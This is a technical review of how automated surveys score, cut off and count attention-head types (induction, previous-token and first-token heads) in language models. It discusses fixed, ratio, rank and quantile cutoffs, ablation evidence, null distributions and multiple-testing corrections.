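# Coverage, cutoffs and unclassified heads in automated surveys of attention heads

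## What a survey of attention heads measures

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main kinds of computation in a transformer. Multi-layer perceptrons process information within one position in the text, and attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads.

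Inspecting a thousand heads by eye is tedious, so researchers automate the job. In a survey of a model's heads, a program scores every head on how closely it matches a described behaviour, applies a cutoff, and reports how many heads of each type the model contains. For example, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher on a test of matching repeated text. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, instead use "survey" to mean a review of published papers.

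### Where a head reads and what it writes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's work can be separated into two parts. One part determines which positions the head reads from. The head turns the vector $x_i$ at the current position into a query, $W_Q x_i$, and the vector $x_j$ at each available position $j$ into a key, $W_K x_j$. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, and a softmax function converts the results into positive weights $a_{i,j}$ that sum to 1 over $j$. In a model that generates text from left to right, only position $i$ and the positions before it are available. The full grid of weights is called the attention pattern.

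The other part settles what the head writes:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_V x_j$$

The value matrix $W_V$ determines what the head reads from each position. The head takes a sum of the results, weighted by the attention weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns that sum into a vector that the head adds to the running total at position $i$. Researchers call the query-key part the QK circuit and the output-value part the OV circuit.

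Neither $W_V$ nor $W_O$ appears in the calculation of $a_{i,j}$, so two heads with identical attention patterns can write entirely different things. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, store every attention pattern, and run it again with the stored patterns held fixed. Where each head reads from can no longer vary, and in the simplified one-layer model they discuss, the output becomes a linear function of the input tokens.

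In real models, a head's attention pattern does not always show what the head writes. An induction head is a head that, at a repeated token A, attends to the token B that followed A earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also require it to raise the probability of B as the next token. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attended to B but favoured other tokens in their output. Judged by attention pattern alone, these would be classed as induction heads. First-token heads put much of their attention on the first position in the text (an attention sink). Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much smaller than those of other tokens. A head can therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token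 and write very little.

### The five steps

A survey has five steps. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) is one example. Much of the detailed evidence on cutoffs comes from this single-author preprint, so it should be read alongside independent results.

1. Choose the test inputs. Xu's main set has 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair A B somewhere in filler text and ends with a second A.
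2. Compute a score for every head. Xu measures attention to six kinds of target: the token after an earlier copy of the current one (induction), the position just before (previous-token), the earlier copy itself (duplicate-token), the first position, the current position, and the positions two to five steps back (local).
3. Apply a cutoff, which Xu sets at 30 times a baseline.
4. Assign labels. A head that clears the cutoff for several types gets the one with the highest score.
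5. Count.

Xu's score is selectivity, the attention to the target positions divided by a baseline for attention to other positions:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. With 256 tokens and one target, a head reaches the cutoff of 30 by putting about 12% of its attention on the target (30 divided by 255), which leaves 88% for anything else. The formula as printed cannot exceed 255 on such sequences, yet Xu reports previous-token values in the millions. The code presumably divides by the head's actual attention to other tokens. In that case the cutoff would correspond to about 10.5% of attention on the target, which is only a small practical difference. The survey's headline result is that the fraction of heads doing identifiable specialised work stays at about 17–19% across an eightfold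 range of model size.

### Three standard scores

Most surveys use plain averages of attention weights. For the induction score, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, feed the model a list of $N$ tokens twice in a row. They average the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

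Their list has 1,000 tokens. Olsson and colleagues insist on random tokens, because in ordinary text a head might attend to B merely as a plausible next word. The previous-token score on $T$ tokens averages the weights one step back:

$$P = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

The appendix of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) computes it on ordinary training text, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the small model GPT-2, uses random tokens. The first-token score comes from Gu and colleagues:

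$$F = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,1}$$

It never falls below $1/T$, since the first token has nothing but itself to attend to.

A small example shows how these behave. Take the sequence A B C A B, which is all the induction formula uses when $N = 3$ (the sixth token, the second C, drops out of the sum). Suppose a head has this invented attention pattern, with each row giving the weights from one position:

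| From | to 1 (A) | to 2 (B) | to 3 (C) | to 4 (A) | to 5 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 1.00 | | | | |
| 2 (B) | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | |
| 3 (C) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| 4 (A) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| 5 (B) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At position 4 the current token is A, which also appears at position 1, so the target is position 2, with weight 0.70. At position 5 the current token is B and the target is position 3, with weight 0.50. The induction score is the average, 0.60. The same grid gives a first-token score of 0.64 and a previous-token score of 0.29. So the head looks like an induction head where the text repeats and attends mostly to the first token elsewhere. A rule that keeps only the highest raw score would classify it as a first-token head.

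The induction score depends on the test sequence as well as the formula. The induction target is always $N-1$ positions back, so with a list of two tokens it is the previous token. A head that always attends to the previous token would then get a perfect induction score of 1. Long lists avoid this by placing the target further back.

The score also depends on how attention is averaged. By default, the *transformer_lens.head_detector module* in TransformerLens, an open-source library for this kind of work, computes the share of a head's total attention that falls on the target cells. In the example, that is 1.2 out of 5, or 0.24, because the total includes the first three rows, which contain no target. Averaging over only the two rows that contain a target gives 0.6, so a head with this pattern would pass a cutoff of 0.3 on the second calculation but not the first. The names of scores vary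 too. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses "prefix matching score", a common name for the induction score, for attention to the earlier A itself.

### Terms for counting

A detector consists of a head score, its test inputs and its cutoff. Changing any of the three gives a different detector, even if the label's name stays the same. A detector suite is the full list of detectors that a survey runs. $L(h)$ denotes the set of labels that the suite gives head $h$, and $n$ is the number of heads in the model.

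A prevalence figure is the number or share of heads that a survey reports to be of a given type, so for a type $d$ the share is the number of heads with $d$ in $L(h)$, divided by $n$. The 3% for Llama-3-8B is one such figure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives another, seven induction heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a cutoff at the 95th percentile of the model's own heads and a test of copying as well as attention. Coverage is the share of heads with at least one label:

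$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{h : L(h) \neq \varnothing\}|}{n}$$

An unclassified head is one that no detector in the suite labels, and the share of unclassified heads is 1 minus coverage.

It follows from the definitions that adding a detector to a suite can never lower coverage and raising a cutoff can never increase it. If heads may hold several labels, the prevalence figures can add up to more than the coverage. The invented head above, with its previous-token score of 0.29, is unclassified in a suite whose only detector is a previous-token score with a cutoff of 0.3. Adding an induction detector with the same cutoff would bring the head into coverage without any change to the head itself.

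An unclassified head may still contribute to the model's computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* lists possible reasons a head looks uninterpretable: the head may have several unrelated roles, it may perform part of a computation spread over many heads, or the analyst may have divided the model into the wrong parts.

### Score, label and function

A survey scores each head on particular inputs and assigns a label based on that score. A head's function is what it contributes to the model's behaviour on the text the model actually handles. Finding that function takes a further test, usually ablation, which involves removing or replacing the head's output and measuring what changes.

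A score can miss what a head does, or be high for a head that has little effect on the model's performance. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5 that works on rhyme. From "gleam" it attends back to the line break after "dream", then copies what it finds there, as a literal induction head would. The induction score counts only exact repeats of a token, so it misses this behaviour. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Removing heads with high first-token scores consistently made little difference. Those heads may matter for other tasks, but the result does not support treating a high score as a sign of importance.

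Surveys rely heavily on the reading side because it is easy to measure. In Anthropic's *headvis*, the code behind the rhyme example, every per-head metric is calculated from the attention weights or the underlying query-key scores, and none uses the value or output matrices.

### From BERT to 36,000 heads

In early work around 2019, researchers plotted the attention patterns of BERT, a Google language model with 144 heads in its base version, and sorted them by eye. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) collects the resulting categories, including heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, to punctuation, or broadly over the whole sequence. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) already gave counts, reporting four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that do so for the next one. It also found that over half the attention in the middle layers went to the separator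 token, a marker between stretches of text, but that changing the attention to that token barely altered BERT's output.

Attention heads of different types were hard to tell apart from the start. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects, but the candidates it found mostly tracked adjacent tokens. The paper attributes this to how often related words in English stand close together, which makes a grammatical head hard to distinguish from a positional one.

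Olsson and colleagues moved the field from pictures to behavioural scores. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times, though never in their largest models. They noted that the scores form a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. A year later, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) showed that the first token often receives more than half of all attention outside the bottom two layers, and surveys began counting first-token heads as well.

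By June 2026, Lin and Chanin's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026) had announced dashboards for over 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models. The site's search tool ranks heads by induction score, previous-token score, attention entropy (how widely a head spreads its attention) or attention to the current token. It returns the highest-ranked heads, so a user who requests the top eight by induction score gets eight, however many induction heads the model has.

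### Counts of what?

Induction scores are easy to obtain, and published figures have begun to conflict. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.34 for the heads of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. That would put most of its heads above 0.3, a level that only about 3% of heads reached in the closely related Llama-3-8B. One measurement used test sequences of 1,000 common tokens and the other used 50 random ones, but this difference hardly seems enough to explain such a large gap.

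Gu and colleagues provide a cleaner case because they changed only the test text. They measured the share of heads in LLaMA3-8B with a first-token score above 0.3. It was 99% on natural text, 91% on random tokens, and zero on a single token repeated throughout. They explain that repeating one token gives every position the same vector, so every position resembles the first and the attention disperses. All three figures are correct and concern the same heads, which raises the question of whether a published percentage describes the model or the detectors chosen to test it.

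## How the cutoff decides which head types appear

Changing the test text reduced the share of first-token heads in LLaMA3-8B from 99% to zero. Even with the same model and text, a different cutoff can raise or lower a head count severalfold. The effect depends on the kind of cutoff.

Surveys commonly use four kinds of cutoff. A fixed value labels every head whose score exceeds a set number, such as 0.3 when the score is a fraction of the head's attention. A ratio labels every head whose attention to the target is at least some multiple of a baseline. A rank labels the k heads with the highest scores, and a quantile labels the highest-scoring share of heads, such as the top 5%. Of these, only a fixed value or a ratio allows a survey to find that a model has no heads of a given type. A top-10 list of induction heads has ten members even in an untrained model with random weights, and a top-5%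 rule gives a prevalence of 5% for every model and every type.

### Rules from 2019

Early studies of BERT-like models mixed several kinds of rule, often within one paper. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) compare these rules in *The heads hypothesis*. The best known is the 90% rule of Voita and colleagues (2019), which classes a head as positional if, at least 90% of the time, the token it attends to most is immediately before or after the current one. Elsewhere in their paper, Pande and colleagues describe the same rule as requiring 90% of the head's attention to fall near the current token. This second version is much stricter. A head that always puts 0.2 of its attention on the previous token and spreads the rest thinly over distant text passes the first version at every position but fails the second.

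For syntactic heads, which link grammatically related words, Voita and colleagues instead required the head to identify the related word at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that guessed from position alone. *What Does BERT Look At?* made a similar comparison but looked for heads that beat the baseline substantially, without setting a numerical cutoff. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* trained an image classifier on pictures of attention patterns, so the boundaries between its types were learned and cannot be expressed as an amount of attention.

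Counts made under such different rules are hard to compare, even for two types of head in one model. Pande and colleagues therefore proposed a single score for all types, which divides a head's average attention to the target tokens by its average attention to all tokens. A head with no preference for the target tokens scores 1. They also added a significance test but conceded that the cutoff remains subjective.

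### A fixed amount of attention

mlxterp's *Tutorial 5*, a guide to a software library for inspecting language models, shows how badly a fixed value can behave on short text. It applies a cutoff of 0.3 to the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B, using a single test sentence: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The program labels 510 heads first-token, 22 current-token and 12 previous-token. That makes 544 labels for 512 heads.

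On a sentence this short, 0.3 is a low bar. Consider a head with no preference at all, which spreads its attention evenly over whatever positions are available. It gives the first token all of its attention at position 1, half at position 2, a third at position 3, and so on. Its first-token score on $T$ tokens is therefore

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

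This value is 0.31 with nine tokens, which is high enough for the label. It is 0.29 with ten tokens, the likely number if the software adds a start-of-text marker, and that is just too low for the label. It drops to 0.07 with 64 tokens.

The tutorial's full pipeline runs the same check on the phrase "Sample text", which makes the problem worse. The standard first-token score is never below $1/T$, so if the software uses that score, every head scores at least 1/2 on two tokens and at least 1/3 on three, and the software would label every head in any model a first-token head.

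Many of the 510 heads probably do favour the first token, since attention sinks are common in Llama models. But a count of 510 leaves only two exceptions in the whole model, and the first two layers alone hold 64 heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a companion to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found no first-token heads in the first two layers of three other models at any training stage it examined. That study used 256 tokens and a cutoff of 30 times baseline. The models differ, so the comparison is indirect, but the short sentence looks like the main reason for the tutorial's result. The tutorial's induction count, 14 heads at the same cutoff of 0.3, is much more believable because it comes from 50 random tokens repeated once, where an even spread would put only 1–2% of a head's attention on the target.

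Gu and colleagues also use 0.3 for first-token heads, but they fix the text at a standard length, such as 64 tokens, when they compare models. They say there is no principled way to find the best cutoff, and they prefer one that is strict and not very sensitive to text length. Their cutoff has since become a convention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies it to Mamba, a type of model that has no attention heads, by calculating an equivalent grid of weights for each channel. Those weights need not sum to 1, so a cutoff of 0.3 there does not represent 30% of the total weight.

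Some studies check whether their conclusions depend on the cutoff. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeated its main comparisons at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and found the same overall trends. This is good evidence for its conclusion about whether certain interventions increase attention sinks, but much weaker evidence about how common sink heads are. An intervention can raise the share of sink heads at all four cutoffs even if that share differs greatly from one cutoff to the next.

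### A multiple of a baseline

A ratio corrects for text length, because an even spread of attention gives each position less as the text grows. Xu uses ratios throughout *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. The study covers seven model configurations: a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained six times from different random starting points, a 124-million-parameter model in the style of GPT-2, three sizes of the open model Pythia (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token.

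A selectivity of 30 is enough for a head to get a label, but the cutoffs for circuits are higher. A head needs an induction selectivity of at least 50 to join what Xu calls the induction circuit, a group of heads tested together by ablation. The previous-token circuit requires 100. For the induction circuit, Xu checks every head's induction selectivity, whatever its label, because some candidates in the larger models are labeled as first-token heads and would otherwise be missed.

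What these multiples mean in attention depends on the baseline. A table for the 51-million-parameter model supports the view that Xu divides by the head's own average attention to the other positions, and not by the constant in the printed formula. It lists a baseline of 0.003 for some heads and 0.004 for others in the same layer, whereas a constant would be the same for all of them. With $n$ available positions and attention $a$ on a single target, the selectivity $s$ is then

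$$s = \frac{a}{(1-a)/(n-1)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{s}{s+n-1}$$

This gives the attention that a head needs in order to reach each cutoff:

| Cutoff | 64 positions | 256 positions | 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 30 times | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 50 times | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 times | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

At 64 positions, a cutoff of 30 times baseline is almost the same test as a fixed cutoff of 0.3. At 1,024 positions, a head can reach 30 times baseline with only 3% of its attention on the pattern being measured, while a fixed cutoff of 0.3 would correspond to about 440 times baseline. A survey that uses a ratio and one that uses a fixed value can therefore disagree widely on long text even if they agree on short text.

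Models that read images have the same issue, since an image may take up hundreds of tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) points out that a head with 0.8 of its image attention on sinks could put the remaining 0.2 on the object in question and still reach 50 times the uniform level there. (In the models it tested, such heads in fact gave the object less than the uniform level.)

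Ratios also magnify differences between the most selective heads. The strongest previous-token head has a selectivity of 27,776 in Xu's 124-million-parameter model and 98 million in Pythia 1B. By the formula above, the first head puts about 99.1% of its attention on the previous token and the second about 99.9997%. Their attention differs by less than one percentage point, but their selectivity differs by a factor of more than 3,000.

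A ratio of 30 is also harder to reach for some types than for others. Xu scores the local type by average attention to the four positions two to five steps back. To average 30 times baseline over all four, a head in a 256-token text needs about 0.08 on each, or 0.32 in total, which is three times what a type with one target requires. When Xu classified the 140 top-ranked heads of three models, at most one came out as local, and the harder test may be part of the reason.

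### Top-ranked heads

A rank cutoff suits a researcher who wants a few good candidates to study. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) needed labels for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They took the ten highest-scoring heads for previous-token behaviour and the ten highest for induction, and labelled those that had no label yet. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) takes the top five heads in each of two models as its retrieval heads, which attend to the passage that holds the answer when a model answers a question about a longer text. A rank cutoff fixes the number of heads selected, so these counts don't show how many such heads exist.

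Making a model rely on a fixed-length list of heads can lower its accuracy. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that only a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B retrieve at any one step of writing an answer. When the researchers made the model rely on exactly the top 10 or top 20 heads at each step, its accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to heads that were not retrieving and were included only to fill the list.

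Tied scores create another problem. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the ten top-scoring heads in two models, one of which had 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, was 0.666, equivalent to eight shared heads. But many heads had identical scores, and the software had been choosing among them in a fixed order. Picking at random among the tied heads, with the scores unchanged, reduced the overlap to about 0.028, or roughly one shared head for every two pairs of lists.

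A quantile cutoff scales with the size of the model. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) uses the top 5% and tests that choice by masking heads in models that answer questions about long illustrated documents. Masking the top 1% left the models with much of their ability to retrieve, so the top 1% excludes some of the heads that matter. Masking the top 10% made their output much more repetitive, which suggests that the top 10% includes heads with other functions. These results put the useful cutoff between 1% and 10%, a wide range that would mean anything from 10 to 102 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

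Other studies of retrieval heads use fixed cutoffs, which also differ. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a default cutoff of 0.1 and says its counts depend on both the cutoff and the length of the text. Across different sets of test texts, it found 81–95 retrieval heads in OLMo, 58–64 in Qwen and 96–98 in Mistral, so OLMo's highest count was only one below Mistral's lowest. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.01. A head's score is the share of the answer's tokens for which it attended most strongly to the matching token in the source text. One match in a 20-token answer scores 0.05, so if the study averages over tests, a head that makes a single match in every fifth test would qualify.

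Researchers also combine different kinds of cutoff. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looks for heads that help a model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by attending to the repeated name, John. To qualify, a head must put at least 0.1 of its attention on John, and at least twice as much on John as on Mary. Without the 0.1 minimum, a head with 0.002 of its attention on John and 0.001 on Mary would qualify. Xu then ranks the qualifying heads and takes the top five. In practice, this limit was stricter than the minimum. The fifth head had 0.20 of its attention on the repeated name in Pythia 1B, 0.17 in OLMo 1B and 0.26 in OLMoE, so any other qualifying head was excluded by its rank.

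### Moving the cutoff and removing the heads

Xu's cutoff of 50 for induction heads came from one model. In Pythia 410M, ablating the eight heads with a selectivity of at least 100 cut accuracy on the induction test from 3.7% to 0.10%, and ablating all eleven heads at 50 or above cut it to zero. Xu then applied the same cutoff to three models with about a billion active parameters, and afterwards checked it by repeating the ablation at cutoffs of 2, 10, 30, 50 and 100. The test has 2,000 sequences, so each percentage converts directly into a number of correct answers:

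| Model | Cutoff | Heads removed | Accuracy left | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (128 heads) | none | 0 | 4.05% | 81 |
| | 50 | 3 | 0.25% | 5 |
| | 30 | 6 | 0.05% | 1 |
| | 10 | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| OLMoE (256 heads) | none | 0 | 4.80% | 96 |
| | 100 | 3 | about 0.05% | 1 |
| | 50 | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| | 30 | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| OLMo 1B (256 heads) | none | 0 | 1.00% | 20 |
| | 100 | 2 | 0.05% | 1 |
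| | 50 | 3 | 0.05% | 1 |

Pythia 1B has fewer induction heads than OLMoE when the cutoff is 50 times baseline, but more when it is 30 times. In Pythia 1B, 2% of heads count as induction heads at a cutoff of 50, 5% at 30 and 9% at 10, and nothing in the scores justifies choosing one of these cutoffs over the others. Xu also suggests a cutoff of 2 as a first filter before closer study, which keeps roughly 21–38% of all heads across the models.

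In OLMoE, by contrast, lowering the cutoff from 50 to 30 adds no heads, so no head has an induction selectivity between those values. This plateau suggests a real group, because the boundary falls in a gap in the scores and two researchers using different cutoffs in this range would still list the same four heads. A slope, as in Pythia 1B, suggests a continuum, where any cutoff separates similar heads. Xu describes OLMoE's plateau as running from 30 to 100 and calls it the strongest sign of a well-separated circuit among the three models. The plateau is slightly shorter than that, because one of the four heads drops out at 100.

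In OLMo 1B, the effect of the ablation plateaus while the number of heads still changes. Two heads above 100 account for 19 of the 20 correct answers, and adding a third at 50 makes no difference. A top-10 list would include at least seven heads below 50 whose removal adds almost nothing to the measured effect, and a top-5% list would contain thirteen heads.

Xu judges the best cutoff to be 10–30 for Pythia 1B, 30–50 for OLMoE and 100 or more for OLMo 1B, but defends 50 as a common default because it captures at least 94% of the ablation effect in each model. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find the heads that matter most for this task. It is weaker for counting the heads, since eight of the eleven heads in Pythia 1B account for the last 6% of the effect.

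Raising the cutoff removes a much larger share of some head types than of others. In Xu's companion study, raising it from 30 to 50 times baseline reduces the number of first-token heads in Pythia 1B by about 15%, from 74 to 63, but halves the number of induction heads, from six to three. The ratio of first-token heads to induction heads therefore rises from about 12 to 21. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 100 reduces the number of previous-token heads from 13 to 8 in Pythia 1B, from 12 to 8 in OLMoE and from 11 to 9 in OLMo 1B. Xu describes previous-token circuits as two to four times the size of induction circuits, but that comparison uses a cutoff of 100 for previous-token heads and 50 for induction heads. With a cutoff of 50 for both, previous-token circuits are three to four times the size.

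Xu's companion study follows the same three models through training and finds that some heads hover around the cutoff of 50, so they can join or leave the circuit with little change in what they do. At a nominal cutoff of 30, the share of first-token heads in the finished Pythia 1B is 54% in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and 57.8% in the companion, a difference of about five heads. The companion also reports that the first induction heads to form overlap only partly with the final ones. This result is less sensitive to the cutoff, since the overlap stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for every cutoff from 30 to 100.

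The models in the sweep get very few answers right even before any heads are removed, so the three extra heads that Pythia 1B gains when the cutoff drops from 50 to 30 account for only four correct answers out of 2,000. Accuracy on this test is also unstable. As a control for the ablation at a cutoff of 10, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B. In the first random draw, accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%, and in eight more it ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu found no consistent explanation. The large drops in the table are probably real, but the small steps between neighbouring cutoffs are within the range that random removals can produce.

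A plateau at zero has another weakness. Once the top four heads of OLMoE are removed, accuracy is already zero, so removing a fifth cannot lower it, even if that head contributes when the model is intact. The companion study reports such a head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, a step in the induction process. Its induction selectivity never rises above 1, so even a cutoff of 2 would miss it. When Xu removed that head alone, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

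## Setting a cutoff against chance

Most of the cutoffs described so far rest on convention, a researcher's judgement or ablation. Researchers can also calibrate a cutoff by comparing a head's score with the scores that heads without the behaviour would produce. Every head must distribute its attention across tokens, so a little will land on any target by chance. These chance scores form a null distribution. If 99% of them fall below a cutoff, the false-alarm rate is 1%, meaning that one in every hundred heads without the behaviour will still get the label.

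To test a single head, a researcher generates $B$ null scores and counts how many are at least as high as the head's real score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in research on the insides of neural networks, gives the usual formula for the resulting p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at or above the head's score}}{B+1}$$

A small p-value means that chance rarely produces such a high score. With $B$ null scores, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 null scores and about 0.002 for 500.

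### Thousands of tests at once

A survey runs so many tests that even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many false labels. Pythia 410M has 384 attention heads, so running six detectors on each head takes 2,304 tests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, these tests would produce about 23 labels even if no head had any of the six behaviours. If the detectors err independently, about 22 different heads would get at least one label, and the survey would report 6% coverage when the correct figure is zero.

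The title of *Dead Salmons* comes from the same mistake in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their software tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some locations appeared to respond to the photographs.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false label below 1%, each of the 2,304 tests would need a p-value of about 0.000004. By the formula above, that requires about 230,000 null scores per test. A cutoff this strict would also miss heads with a real but modest preference.

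The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false labels among the labels a survey assigns. It ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $i$ at which $p_i \le 0.05 \times i/m$. Every test up to that rank yields a label, and on average no more than 5% of these labels are false if the tests are independent. This suits counting heads, where a few false labels among a hundred do little harm. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the procedure to comparisons between pairs of models.

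Another approach bases the cutoff on the highest score that any head reaches by chance. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for heads whose output shows whether a model is about to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They scored how well each head's output separated the two outcomes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then they shuffled the outcomes 200 times, rescored every head each time, and kept the highest score from each shuffle. They set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of those highest scores.

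In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, the best of 336 heads scored 0.677, just below the cutoff of 0.678. Luck alone could produce a best score that high, even though it looks well above guessing. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the cutoff was 0.821 and twelve of 784 heads exceeded it.

Aamir and Bin Adil had also planned a separate cutoff for each head, two standard deviations above its average shuffled score. This should have been the easier of the two tests, but some heads had occasional extreme scores under shuffling, which inflated the standard deviation. The best head in the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.840 and would have needed 0.924 to pass. They recommend dropping the separate cutoff and correcting for the number of heads without assuming a particular shape for the null distribution.

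### Consistency across inputs

Pande and colleagues raise a different concern, which is that a high average may come from a few unusual inputs. They score each head with their attention ratio on 1,000 inputs. Their null hypothesis is that the head's true average score is 3 or less. With a sample average $\bar\beta$ and a standard deviation $s$, the test is

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{1000}}$$

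A head gets the label if the p-value for $z$ is below 0.05, which requires $z$ to be above about 1.64. Each role has its own test, so one head can have several roles.

This test does not compare heads with chance, because a head with no preference would score 1 rather than 3. They chose 3 because it is the first whole number above 2.8, the average score across all heads, roles and inputs. Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, which they take as a sign that the test separates heads clearly, but with 1,000 inputs almost any cutoff would do the same. If a head's scores have a standard deviation of 2, its p-value falls in that range only when its average is between 2.9 and 3.1. The test therefore moves the effective cutoff from 3 to about 3.1, and the choice of 3 still decides most labels.

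Pande and colleagues applied the test to four versions of BERT, each trained further for a different language task. On average, 73% of the 144 heads were delimiter heads, which attend to the special markers at the start of the text and between sentences, and 9% had no role. Diagrams in the paper show that many heads had several roles, but the paper doesn't give an overall total. On average, 71% of syntactic heads were also local heads. When the researchers divided the roles into nine narrower ones, one head in the seventh layer had eight of them.

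A cutoff of 3 is easy to reach for some of these roles. On a 50-token input with two delimiters, a head needs to put only 12% of its attention on the delimiters. For block heads, which attend to tokens in the same sentence, a score of 3 is practically impossible under the printed formula, because a score cannot exceed the input length divided by the number of target tokens, which averages about 2 over an input of two sentences. Yet the paper reports block heads on all three tasks that use sentence pairs. One possible explanation is that the code counts the blank padding after short inputs as tokens. That would raise every score, including that of a head with no preference, so a cutoff of 3 would be less strict than it seems.

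The paper describes no correction for the number of tests, which is 2,304 (four roles, four models and 144 heads per model). But the 5% error rate applies only to heads whose true average is right at 3, and a head well below that would almost never pass. Multiple testing is therefore probably a smaller problem here than the choice of cutoff.

### Attention to a random position

Xu builds a null from the same head and the same text by changing the target. The method has four steps:

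1. Measure each head's induction selectivity in the usual way.
2. Pick a random position with no special role and calculate the selectivity for that position instead.
3. Repeat this 500 times for each model.
4. Take the 99th percentile of the results as the model's noise floor.

The floor was below 2 in every model Xu checked. In a 256-token text, a selectivity of 2 corresponds to less than 1% of a head's attention, so a head can beat chance with very little of its attention. About 5% to 27% of heads exceed the floor, depending on the model. Xu's cutoffs of 30 and 50 are far above the level of accidental attention, but the null gives no reason to prefer 30 to 10.

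The 99th percentile of 500 draws depends on roughly the five highest values, so the floor is somewhat uncertain. Xu also uses one floor for a whole model, although heads spread their attention differently. If a head has several scattered peaks, a random position will sometimes land on one, which is less likely to happen with a head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token. The false-alarm rate may therefore average 1% and still be much higher for heads with scattered peaks. At 1%, about four of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M would exceed the floor by chance for induction alone, the only type for which Xu reports a null.

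Xu acknowledges that trying many attention patterns creates a multiple-testing problem, and proposes reducing the number of tests by starting with the heads whose output varies most across inputs. But this doesn't help the search for induction heads, which covers every head in the model.

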